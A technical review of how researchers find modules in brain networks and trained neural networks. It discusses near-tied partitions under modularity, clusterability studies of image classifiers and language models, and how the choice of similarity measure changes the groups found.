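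Aref and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with Good and colleagues' view. They found that 89% of their 80 networks have only one optimal partition. When a network had several, they were usually almost identical. For example, the four optimal partitions of a protein network differ only in where they place two nodes. The exception was a graph of US states that share a land border, which has two optimal partitions with a similarity of 0.34 because one merges five of the other's groups. Aref and colleagues infer that the many competing partitions in the literature may come from a failure to maximise modularity, and that maximising it properly usually gives one distinct answer.

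This reply works only if we know the edges exactly and can always find the best partition. On the Facebook network, one missing or mistaken friendship could easily reverse the order of the top two partitions. Exact methods also fall far short of the network sizes that matter for neural networks. A graph that links every pair of just 1,000 neurons by their similarity has 499,500 edges, more than 170 times as many as the largest network in these studies.

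A search can reach the maximum modularity every time and still miss other partitions that score equally well. Ansótegui and colleagues found 18 networks with more than one optimal partition, and in 11 of these the optimal partitions could not all be mapped onto one another by a symmetry of the graph. When they reran the search algorithm VieClus on some of the 18, in several cases it returned the same optimal partition from more than 1,000 random seeds.

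### Brain networks

*Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2011) provides more reassuring evidence. Rubinov and Sporns studied 18 networks of the resting human brain, each averaged over the people scanned at one site. The nodes are 112 brain regions, and the weight between two regions is the correlation between their activity, which can be negative. Graphs built from the activations of an artificial neural network are often similar, with a weight for every pair of units. Rubinov and Sporns used a version of Q that also increases when negatively correlated regions are placed in different modules.

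They ran Louvain 1,000 times on each network and improved each result by moving single nodes. They then randomly changed these partitions to get a million candidates per network, and kept those that scored within 1% of the highest score found. As a null model, they shuffled each network's connections while preserving the weights and each region's number of positive and negative connections, and nearly preserving each region's total weight.

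The real networks had many near-optimal partitions and the shuffled ones had very few. The real networks' partitions differed substantially from one another, but much less than the shuffled networks' partitions did.

The 1% rule explains some of the difference in the number of qualifying partitions. If the maximum score is 0.4, partitions within 0.004 of it qualify, but if it is 0.1, they must be within 0.001. Shuffling lowers the maximum, so fewer partitions qualify. The rule can't explain the distances, since the shuffled networks' partitions were further apart even though their scores had to fall within a narrower range.

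A simulation by Rubinov and Sporns helps explain this pattern. They gradually randomised the connections in a network of 100 nodes that began as four perfectly separate groups. At first the search found about one near-optimal partition. The number of partitions rose to a peak partway to randomness and then fell, while the distance between them rose sharply around the peak and stayed high. Real brain networks, with many partitions at moderate distances, look like the middle of this range.

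These results are compatible with those from *T. pallidum*, where the real network looked worse than the random graph, because the two studies measured different things. The brain study measured how much a graph's partitions disagree, and the *T. pallidum* test measured how that disagreement is divided between large and small groups. A real network's partitions can disagree less than a random graph's even if a larger share of their disagreement is about the largest groups.

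The brain networks are also smaller and seem to have only a few main groups, so a wrong merger has a larger effect. But all the brain partitions started from Louvain, which covered only part of the range in *T. pallidum*, so the true distances may be larger. The shuffled networks went through the same procedure, so the comparison between real and shuffled networks is more trustworthy than the distances themselves.

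Discarding weak connections did not reduce the number of near-optimal partitions, even though sparser graphs offer fewer ways to merge groups. When Rubinov and Sporns kept only the strongest 10% of the connections and ignored their weights, the number of near-optimal partitions was high. They attribute this to the loss of information that would have distinguished between partitions.

They don't regard all of the disagreement as error. A brain region may work with different systems at different times, but a partition has to put it in just one group. In that case, several partitions together would describe the brain better than the highest-scoring one alone.

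### What near-optimal partitions have in common

Some summary statistics are more stable than the groups themselves. In *T. pallidum*, mean module density was fairly stable across the annealing sample (its standard deviation was about 16% of the mean), but the distribution of group sizes varied much more. A statement such as "this network has two large modules and many small ones" may therefore be true of only some high-scoring partitions.

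The number of groups can also vary, as it did on the Facebook network. Morea found partitions with different numbers of groups but nearly the same score in a network of collaborations on European research projects.

Some sets of nodes tend to stay together. Rubinov and Sporns looked for pairs of brain regions that shared a group in more than 90% of the partitions, averaged over all 18 networks. These pairs formed four modules, each spanning both halves of the brain. One contained the main areas for touch, movement and hearing, and another was mostly visual. But 41 of the 112 regions belonged to none of the four. Some of this instability must come from differences between the sites, since partitions of different networks differed more than partitions of the same network.

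Morea's collaboration network likewise had a stable core, and only a small set of nodes had ambiguous module membership. *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* reports a similar result for networks of fossil hoofed mammals, using Infomap instead of modularity. Across 10,000 runs, the core modules of the best partition reappeared with a probability close to 1.

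Both results come from rerunning a single algorithm, so they could overstate how stable the cores are. Morea's systematic search can't correct for this because it leaves the core fixed. In *T. pallidum*, where the sample came from annealing, even the largest groups differed between partitions.

Good and colleagues recommend measuring any other property on many high-scoring partitions and checking how much it varies. They add that a property that varies little in a small network may vary a lot in a larger one, because the number of partitions with nearly equal scores grows rapidly with network size.

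## How studies turn a trained network into modules

To find modules in a network, researchers choose the units, the edge weights and a score, search for a partition that scores well, and interpret the groups. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a pipeline of this kind that turns a network into a graph, clusters the graph and tests the result statistically. Published studies differ at every step, and some don't use Q at all, so the results on partitions with nearly equal Q apply more directly to some studies than to others.

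### Clustering the weights of image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) built graphs using only a network's weights. For fully connected networks, each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of the weight between them. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each holding the output of one filter.

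Their score was the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a partition into groups $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, it is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group, so a low n-cut means well-separated groups. In the two-triangle example, each triangle has degree 7 and one edge leaving it, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.286. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share that leaves a group.

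Unlike Q, the n-cut has no null model. Merging two groups never raises it, so a single group holding every node gets the best possible score, 0. The n-cut is therefore useful only for comparing partitions with the same number of groups, and the researcher has to choose that number. Filan and colleagues chose 12. They got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but with 2 groups no network's score was distinguishable from chance.

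Finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so the researchers used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. The algorithm calculates 12 eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge weights and uses them to give each neuron 12 coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to be close together. K-means clustering then sorts the neurons into 12 groups, each around a centre. The result depends on where the centres start, so the software runs k-means from 10 random starts and keeps the best result.

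As a null model, they shuffled the weights within each layer of the trained network 50 times and clustered each shuffled network the same way.

Most of the fully connected networks learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Near the end of training, the researchers pruned them, setting 90% of the weights to zero. They trained some with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and some with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights toward zero. The table gives average results for five pruned networks of each kind.

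| Pruned network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
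| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), CIFAR-10 photographs, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Dropout made the fully connected networks more clusterable, but this result doesn't hold for every kind of network. The small convolutional networks were less clusterable than their shuffled versions, and the L1 networks were much less clusterable than theirs.

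Some networks trained with a different penalty, L2, had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues felt that such a score did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained these networks until the problem went away. That was reasonable, but it means the partition with the best score was not always what they meant by modules.

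### What the shuffle test supports

The shuffle test supports the claim that many trained networks are more modular than expected by chance. The comparison is fair because the same search runs on the real and shuffled networks, and shuffling within layers preserves the layers and the distribution of weights.

In a further test, the researchers shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned networks, which kept the wiring fixed, and the networks were still more clusterable than their shuffled versions. They also trained networks on random images with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but ten networks that memorised a smaller random dataset all were. The structure therefore seems to come from learning rather than from the training procedure alone.

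The effect is not large. In the pruned MNIST networks with dropout, about 70% of the edge weight leads out of the average group, compared with 77% after shuffling and roughly 86% before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A difference can also be highly significant statistically but tiny. ResNet-34, a larger image classifier, has an n-cut of 6.318, while its shuffled versions average 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The gap is 57 standard deviations but less than half a percentage point of the edge weight.

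The test compares only scores, so it provides no evidence that the 12 groups are the network's modules. A very different partition of the same network might also score higher than the shuffled networks.

It doesn't show that the groups are functional either, though Filan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They trained networks on pairs of shrunken digits placed side by side. When the digits were unrelated and the network had to add them, it could process the two halves separately. These networks exceeded their shuffled versions in clusterability by more than networks trained on pairs of the same digit did. If different parts of a network handle different kinds of input, training on a mixture of two datasets should also make it more clusterable than training on either one, but it did not.

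They concluded only that the results give hope that networks are "in some sense modular". *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) later reported direct tests of whether the groups matter to performance and respond to consistent features. Some of the groups that clustering found met both criteria, but others did not.

### Grouping a language model's weight matrices

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used much larger units. Each node is one of the seven weight matrices in a layer of a language model such as Llama 2. They call each matrix a module and each group of matrices a community.

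Building the edges took several steps. They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had GPT-3.5 pick the skills that each question required, such as reasoning or working memory, from a list of 53. They then pruned the language model separately for each question set and recorded what fraction of each matrix survived, counting it for less if pruning had changed the model's accuracy. Combining the two sets of data gave a number $B_{ik}$ for how strongly skill $i$ is associated with matrix $k$. The edge weight between matrices $k$ and $l$ is

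$$P_{kl} = \sum_i B_{ik}B_{il}$$

None of these terms is negative, so almost every pair of matrices has an edge. This gives each group many possible partners, as in the densely connected version of the ring of cliques. Bhandari and colleagues thinned out the edges with a random procedure that produces a different graph each time.

They ran Louvain 100 times and built a co-assignment matrix, which gives the fraction of runs that put each pair of nodes in the same group. They then got a single partition by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every node alone and repeatedly joins the closest groups. In the supplement, the rule for deciding which groups are closest is Ward's, but in a figure caption it is average linkage, and the caption also mentions running Louvain at several resolutions. These choices can produce different groups.

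Bhandari and colleagues say that the procedure gives "a more reliable partitioning", not that the partition is unique. The procedure does reduce the effect of Louvain's randomness, but they don't report how closely the 100 runs agreed. All 100 runs also used the same randomly thinned graph, so the co-assignment matrix can't show how much the thinning changed the groups.

The study found that the communities have significantly different mixes of skills. This is partly a result of the method, because the edges come from shared skills. The study did not compare the modularity, Q, with its value in randomised graphs.

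They also trained the language models further while updating only one community's matrices. As a control, they updated an equal number of matrices of the same types from one or two layers away. Updating a community changed the weights more than updating the control matrices did, but it didn't improve accuracy any more. Updating every matrix worked best. They conclude that knowledge in these models is distributed rather than strictly modular.

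This is only moderate evidence against the communities being functional modules. Neighbouring layers may have similar functions, in which case the control set would resemble the community. And further training shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs it.

### Grouping learned features

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each of its 12 layers has 24,576 features, so the graph has about 295,000 nodes. Edges connect only features in adjacent layers, so 6.6 billion are possible.

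One study built four graphs, each with a different measure of how similarly two features behave on 10 million tokens of text (words or parts of words). One graph uses the correlation between the features' activations. Another uses the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. The other two use the share of one feature's active tokens on which the other feature is also active, calculated once for each feature in the pair. The study then used the Louvain and Leiden algorithms to divide the graphs into modules.

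The groups shown are often easy to interpret. One concerns the programming language C++, and another links a general feature for the word "evidence" in an early layer to a feature specific to court cases. Within a layer, the features in some of these groups also point in similar directions, although the algorithm had no information about direction. These results are encouraging, but the examples are only a selection of the groups found.

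One group of 24 features covers two names, "allen" and "adams", which may be a case of the resolution limit. Suppose the features for each name have a total degree of 20 and the graph's edge weights sum to 100,000. Merging the names then raises Q if the edges between them have a total weight above 20 × 20 / 200,000 = 0.002. The weakest edge in the graph has a weight of 0.1, so any one edge between them would be enough.

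The standard null model also fits this graph badly, because it allows an edge between any two features. If all features had the same degree, only about 15% of the edges in the randomised graph would join adjacent layers, whereas all the real edges do. The expected weight between adjacent layers would then be too low by a factor of about 6.5, so merging groups across them would raise modularity more than it should. Balcells and colleagues suggest trying algorithms designed for layered graphs.

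They acknowledge that the method has "myriad hyperparameters", including the edge threshold and whether to use weights at all, and they varied the graph to get different partitions. They report no reruns with different seeds and no measure of how similar the partitions were. The correlations barely changed when they used ten times as much text, but even small changes in edge weights can change which partition scores highest. The choice of similarity measure may matter more, since Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found that measures based on a unit's inputs give very different groups from measures based on its effects.

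Balcells and colleagues tested whether the edges reflect causal effects by setting one feature to zero and measuring the change in a feature in the next layer. On average, more similar pairs showed larger effects. This is some evidence that the edges reflect causal effects, but the researchers did not ablate whole groups of features.

### Training a network to fit a chosen partition

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, worked in the opposite direction. They chose a partition first and trained the network to fit it. In each layer they treated, they divided the input neurons and the output neurons into four equal blocks of consecutive neurons. They measured clusterability as

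$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside blocks}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

A random division into $k$ equal blocks gives about $1/k$. During training, they rewarded a high $C$ as well as good predictions.

Ordinary networks had low clusterability scores. On an image classifier, even spectral clustering into two groups scored only about 0.6, versus 0.5 for a random division. Training for clusterability raised the scores greatly. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the score with four blocks rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the data.

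Golechha and colleagues call their choice of partition arbitrary. They had tried starting from groups that a clustering algorithm found, but this gave no lasting advantage. So training can give a network clear modules even though a different partition would probably have worked about as well. The modules would then be easy to identify, but they would reflect the analyst's choice rather than anything the network had learned.

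They tested the blocks by ablation. In the image classifier, one block could recognise trucks almost on its own, and the network could not recognise them without it. This looks like good evidence for a functional module, although the blocks specialised too when they divided up an ordinary network. In Gemma, a language model they trained on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialised with or without the extra training.

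*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper, reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". A circuit is the part of a network needed for a particular task. The 2025 paper keeps only part of this claim. The image classifier's circuits were smaller (those in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average), but its blocks were no more specialised than those of an ordinary network. Specialised groups are therefore weak evidence for a particular partition unless studies show that other partitions do worse.

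### How the studies compare

The table summarises what each study did.

| | Filan and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues | Balcells and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Neurons or channels, joined by absolute weights | Weight matrices, joined by shared skills | Learned features, joined by one of four similarity measures | Neurons on either side of a layer, joined by squared weights |
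| Objective | n-cut with 12 groups | Q | Q | Share of squared weight inside four chosen blocks |
| Algorithm | Spectral clustering | Louvain, then hierarchical clustering | Louvain and Leiden | Training the network itself |
| Reruns | 10 k-means starts (100 for the largest networks) | 100 Louvain runs | None reported | Not applicable |
| Stability measure | None for the groups | Co-assignment matrix, with no overall figure for agreement | None | None |
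| Null model | 50 or 100 shuffled networks | None for Q | None | Random division, ordinary networks |
| Causal test | None | Further training of one community | Ablation of single features | Ablation of blocks |

None of the four studies claims that its partition is the only correct one, though a diagram with one colour per group could give that impression. None measures how much its partition differs from others that score nearly as well.

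### How close the near-ties are likely to be

The results on near-ties in Q apply directly to the two studies that used Louvain or Leiden. How serious the problem is depends mainly on the number of groups, and there is a simple way to estimate it. Merging all the groups into one brings Q down to zero, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from merging each pair separately. With $k$ groups there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the average merger costs

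$$\frac{2Q}{k(k-1)}$$

This holds for any graph and any partition, and at least one merger costs no more than the average.

| Groups | Largest cost of merging two equal groups | Average cost of a merger, as a share of Q | Ways to combine the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 17% | 15 |
| 6 | 0.056 | 6.7% | 203 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 1.5% | about 4.2 million |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.5% | about 52 trillion |

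With six groups, a typical merger lowers modularity by a noticeable amount. With 20, the average merger falls within the 1% margin that Rubinov and Sporns used to define a near-optimal partition of a brain network. With 12, only mergers that lower modularity by less than average fall within that margin. A computer can score all 4.2 million ways of combining 12 groups, so a researcher could list every near-tie produced by merging. The true number of near-ties is higher, because the list would leave out partitions that redraw the boundaries between groups.

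Graphs of learned features probably have many more groups. The C++ group is number 1229 in Balcells and colleagues' online browser, which suggests that the partition has more than 1,200 groups. If so, at least one merger lowers Q by less than 0.0000014. Many of the mergers that lower Q least would combine groups with no edges between them, and the result would clearly not be a module. Mergers of connected groups, such as the groups for "allen" and "adams", are a more serious concern.

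### Near-ties when the number of groups is fixed

The same estimate doesn't apply to the n-cut. When the number of groups is fixed at 12, merging two of them leaves 11, so the resulting partition isn't a candidate unless another group is split. Researchers therefore can't infer near-ties in n-cut from the results on Q and have to test for them.

In the ring of 24 cliques, the number of tied or nearly tied partitions depends on the number of groups chosen. With 24 groups, the partition with one clique per group has the lowest n-cut, and no other partition ties with it. With 23 groups, two neighbouring cliques have to share a group, and any of the 24 neighbouring pairs can do so, so 24 partitions tie exactly. With 12 groups, the two ways of pairing up the whole ring tie at 0.545. Another 264 partitions, each with one group of three cliques, one single clique and ten pairs, score 0.576. These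 are far fewer than the 103,682 partitions that score close to the best under Q, but the n-cut still gives a unique answer only if the researcher has chosen the right number of groups.

Some near-ties carry over directly. If all $k$ groups have the same total degree, then

$$\text{n-cut} = k - 1 - kQ$$

so the two scores rank such partitions in the same order. Swapping subgroups between two groups, for example, changes the n-cut very little whenever it changes Q very little and leaves the groups equal in degree.

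A rough calculation suggests that other partitions would also pass the shuffle test. The pruned MNIST networks without dropout have an n-cut of 8.88 across 12 groups, so on average 74% of a group's edge weight goes to other groups. If the groups have equal total degree and are equally connected to one another, merging two of them lowers that share to 67% for the merged group. Splitting a third group into equal halves, with half of its internal weight cut, raises the share to 87% for each half. The new n-cut is about 9.07. The shuffled networks average 9.18 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so this partition would probably have a lower n-cut than nearly all of them as well. There are 660 ways to choose which groups to merge and split, even before counting the ways to divide the third group.

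This shows that more than one partition of a network can pass the shuffle test. It doesn't show that the networks have alternatives nearly as good as the best partition, since 9.07 is noticeably worse than 8.88. Closer alternatives would exist if some of the groups had natural subgroups, because splitting such a group would cut less weight.

Spectral clustering tends to hide any other partitions that score nearly as well as the one it reports. The eigenvectors are the same every time, apart from numerical details, and k-means keeps only the best result from its random starts. Filan and colleagues raised the number of starts from 10 to 100 when they found that clustering was less stable for the largest networks. This makes the reported partition more consistent but gives no information about the discarded ones. Keeping the result of every start would reveal some of them.

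## How the measure of similarity changes the modules

Even a perfect search would find only the best partition of the graph the researcher had built. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange et al. built eight graphs of the same neurons, weighting the edges of each graph by a different measure of similarity, and maximised Q on every one. The groups they found depended heavily on whether the measure compared what drives the neurons or what the neurons affect.

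### Four ways to compare two neurons

Lange et al. treat a module as a cluster of neurons that do similar things, and they look for modules in one hidden layer at a time. Let $h_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and let there be $K$ inputs. Their first measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k}\bigl(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\bigr)\bigl(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\bigr)\right|$$

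It is high if the two activations rise and fall together, or if one reliably rises when the other falls.

The second measure, input sensitivity, uses the gradient $\nabla_x h_i$, which lists how much the neuron's activation changes when each pixel of the input changes slightly. Two neurons are similar if the same small changes affect both:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\nabla_x h_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla_x h_j(x_k)\right|$$

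Output sensitivity compares the neurons' effects instead. If $y_c$ is the network's output for class $c$, then

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The last measure uses the loss $L$, the error that training reduces. Its second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

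This is high if changing one neuron's activation alters how much the loss depends on the other's.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides $S_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ so that a few highly variable neurons can't dominate the graph. For covariance, this gives the absolute correlation.

Lange et al. call covariance and input sensitivity upstream measures because they depend on how inputs affect the neurons. Output sensitivity and the loss Hessian are downstream measures because they depend on how the neurons affect the output.

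The upstream and downstream partitions of a layer can be very different. Suppose that a layer has four neurons, where a and b respond to one kind of pen stroke and c and d to another, while a and c push the output toward one digit and b and d toward another. The upstream graph then has edges a–b and c–d, and the downstream graph has edges a–c and b–d. The best partition of each graph has a modularity of 0.5 on that graph and −0.5 on the other. The two partitions are 2 bits apart, the greatest possible distance for four nodes.

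### The experiment and its results

In the preprint, Lange et al. trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings, which varied the strength of an L2 penalty on the weights, an L1 penalty or dropout. They discarded 21 networks with a test accuracy below 80%, leaving 249, and used 500 untrained networks as controls. The published version adds networks with 256-neuron layers and networks with five hidden layers, and uses 100 untrained controls for each architecture.

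A spectral method first split the layer repeatedly into groups, keeping only splits that raised Q. A random search then moved single neurons between groups, sometimes accepting a lower Q, and kept the best partition it found. This partition rarely had more than six groups. Untrained networks mostly gave about as many, so the number of groups is not a sign of learned structure.

Lange et al. compared the partitions that all eight measures produced for each layer of every network. On average, the upstream measures agreed well with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Normalising made little difference, and the pattern persisted in the wider and deeper networks.

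The downstream measures already agreed with one another in untrained networks, but the upstream measures agreed only after training. Training also slightly narrowed the gap between the two families.

### Why the two families can disagree

The formulas explain much of this pattern. Each output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. Neuron $i$ in that layer affects the ten outputs through its ten outgoing weights, $w_i$, so output sensitivity reduces to $|w_i \cdot w_j|$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, the Hessian measure is $|w_i^\top M w_j|$, where $M$ depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the digits. Both measures compare the same outgoing weights, so some agreement between them follows from their definitions.

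Upstream measures depend instead on the weights leading into the neurons and on the input images. In an untrained network, the incoming and outgoing weights are independent random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the two families of measures to agree. Training links the two sets of weights, because the update to a neuron's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights. Neurons with similar effects on the output therefore tend to receive similar updates, which could explain why the gap narrows.

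The upstream measures can also disagree with each other. Lange et al. found little agreement among them in networks with weak penalties or little dropout, but the agreement became strong as either increased. Part of the reason may be that the corner pixels of MNIST images are always blank. The weights from these pixels can't affect a neuron's activation, but they still count toward its input sensitivity. Without a penalty, training leaves these weights at their random starting values, while an L1 or L2 penalty shrinks them. This would not explain why dropout has a similar effect.

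### A high score from near-copies

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures, although Lange et al. had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between neurons in the same group and neurons in different ones. Lange et al. concluded that dropout makes neurons in a group behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that when one drops out, another can supply the same information.

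Suppose 64 neurons form four groups of 16, with a similarity of 0.4 inside groups and 0.2 between them. The partition into these groups has a modularity of 0.135. If the similarity inside groups rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the modularity of the same partition rises to 0.334. The increase comes from greater redundancy within the groups, while the division of work between them stays the same.

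Filan and colleagues found that dropout also makes many networks' weights more clusterable, and Lange et al. suggest that redundancy may be the cause there too. Dropout's effect on Q was weaker in Lange et al.'s wide networks, but in their deeper networks it was even larger for the upstream measures.

A module is ordinarily a part that solves a subproblem, and its components usually do different things, so a graph whose edges measure similarity is poorly suited to finding one. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies two measures to features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Cosine similarity, which compares the features' directions, mostly picked out near-duplicates. A measure of how features interact picked out pairs that both contribute to a neuron's behaviour but may differ in meaning.

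The null model also fits similarity graphs poorly. If neuron a is a near-copy of b, and b of c, then a must resemble c, but the null model doesn't account for this. A similarity graph can therefore have a high Q for reasons unrelated to modules. Lange et al. acknowledge that this null model may not suit groups of similar neurons, and treat Q as only a proxy for modular design. Their comparison with untrained networks is more informative than the raw score, because the graphs of untrained networks have the same problem.

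### How much of the disagreement could come from the search

According to Lange et al., any difference between two partitions of the same layer is "due entirely to the different choices" of similarity measure. But their search for partitions is partly random, and a graph can have several partitions with nearly equal modularity, so some of the difference could come from the search.

Random variation in the search can't explain most of the gap between the families, because measures within a family, such as covariance and its normalised version, gave similar groups. If random moves often led the search to very different partitions of the same graph, those groups would differ too. The small number of groups also makes this explanation less likely, because with so few groups a typical merger lowers Q noticeably.

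This argument has two weaknesses. First, the spectral step is deterministic, so similar graphs will tend to start the random search from similar partitions. The search could then return similar groups for two measures in the same family even if each graph had quite different partitions that scored just as well. Second, the upstream measures hardly agree in weakly regularised networks, so the argument is weak for those networks.

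The search could be rerun many times on each graph with the same measure but different starting points. The average agreement between these reruns would show how much agreement to expect if the measure made no difference. Lange et al. reran the search on a random 5% of their graphs, starting with all neurons in one group instead of using the spectral method. They compared the scores, which were never higher than the original ones, but not the groups.

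The published version of Lange et al.'s study includes a different check, prompted by an anonymous reviewer who pointed out that two dissimilar partitions might have similar values of Q. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the partitions found on graphs $A$ and $B$, the check scores each on the other's graph and takes the average:

$$\frac{Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)}{2}$$

If the partitions differed only because of near-ties, like the two ways of pairing up the ring of 24 cliques, swapping them would barely lower modularity. In the four-neuron example, swapping lowers the average modularity from 0.5 to −0.5. Lange et al. report that the test confirmed the overall pattern. This is better evidence against near-ties than the agreement within families.

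The test still uses only one partition per graph, so it could miss a partition that scores nearly as well as the best on both graphs. A direct check would be to find the partition with the highest average Q across the two graphs. For the four neurons, that average is never above 0, so the graphs have no good partition in common. Lange et al. did not run this check on their networks, but given their evidence, the choice of measure is still the most likely cause of most of the disagreement.

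### Evidence from larger models

Lange et al. thought that upstream and downstream similarity might align better in larger networks with more structured tasks. No one appears to have repeated their comparison on a large language model, though several studies are relevant to parts of it.

*Transformer Connectomics* gives the same attention heads two sets of edge weights. One measures how strongly an earlier head writes into the directions that a later head reads. The other is the correlation between the heads' activity, after removing an influence that all heads share. The two sets are almost uncorrelated across the whole model (−0.03 in GPT-2, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B), but in Pythia the correlation falls from 0.40 in the early layers to about zero or slightly negative in the late layers.

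With correlations this weak, the two graphs probably have different modules, but the study partitioned only the activity graph. It also used a single random seed and kept the partition with the highest score across 16 values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 2. Raising $\gamma$ lowers every partition's score, so the highest score will nearly always be at 0.5, the value that favours the largest groups.

The closest comparison of partitions comes from Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They clustered about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from the language model Gemma-2-2B in two ways, by how often features were active in the same stretch of text and by how similar their directions were. The two sets of groups matched better than chance by 954 standard deviations, but with so many features, even slight agreement would be highly statistically significant.

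A feature's direction also does not isolate the feature's downstream effects. It determines what the feature adds to the activations that later layers receive, but it often resembles the direction that makes the feature active. The result shows that two different measures can find some of the same structure, but it does not settle whether features that are active together also have similar effects.

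What activates an individual feature can clearly differ from what the feature does. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that is active on words such as "on" but mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions based on a feature's inputs with descriptions based on its effects, and each kind did better on tests of what it was based on, often by a wide margin. Attention heads may show a similar mismatch. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) points out that heads can be active together because they share an upstream driver, while contributing little to the output.

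However, three measures of specialisation broadly agreed in Béna and Goodman's (2021) *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They built small networks with modules specified in advance and measured the modules' specialisation using weight masks, retraining and correlations. But measuring how specialised given modules are is easier than working out which neurons belong together.

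### Near-ties and different questions

Degeneracy occurs within one graph, when many different partitions have nearly equal modularity. The upstream and downstream groups come from different graphs, built with different measures of similarity, so they could differ even if each graph had a single, clear best partition.

The two problems therefore need different responses. More precise edge weights might break a near-tie, and a more thorough search would at least show how many partitions have nearly equal scores. Neither would make the upstream and downstream measures agree, because neurons that respond to the same inputs can still have different effects. Researchers have to choose between the measures according to their question. An upstream measure is the natural choice for predicting which neurons will be active together on a new image, while a downstream measure is better suited to grouping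 neurons by what they contribute to the output.

A network could then have one canonical decomposition for its inputs and another for its outputs. To call either one *the* decomposition of the network, a researcher would need a reason to prioritize inputs or outputs. Lange et al. leave open which of the two defines what a neuron represents.

A researcher who combines both kinds of information in one measure still has to choose how much weight each gets. Combining them can also hide real structure. Each of the two four-neuron graphs has two clear modules, but adding the graphs together with equal weight produces a square, which has no modules because no partition of it scores above 0.

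Both problems can occur together, and trying several measures of the same kind tests only part of the uncertainty. Balcells and colleagues, for example, built graphs of GPT-2's features with four measures of similarity, but all four compare when features are active. Even if the four graphs had given the same groups, that would not show that features in a group have similar effects.

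## How the choice of units changes the modules

The upstream and downstream partitions differed, but both grouped the same neurons. If every neuron contributes to two functions, no grouping of neurons will separate those functions, whatever the edge weights, so a researcher needs to use something other than neurons as nodes.

### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons has to carry two numbers, $a$ for one task and $b$ for another. Training might produce the activations

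$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}$$

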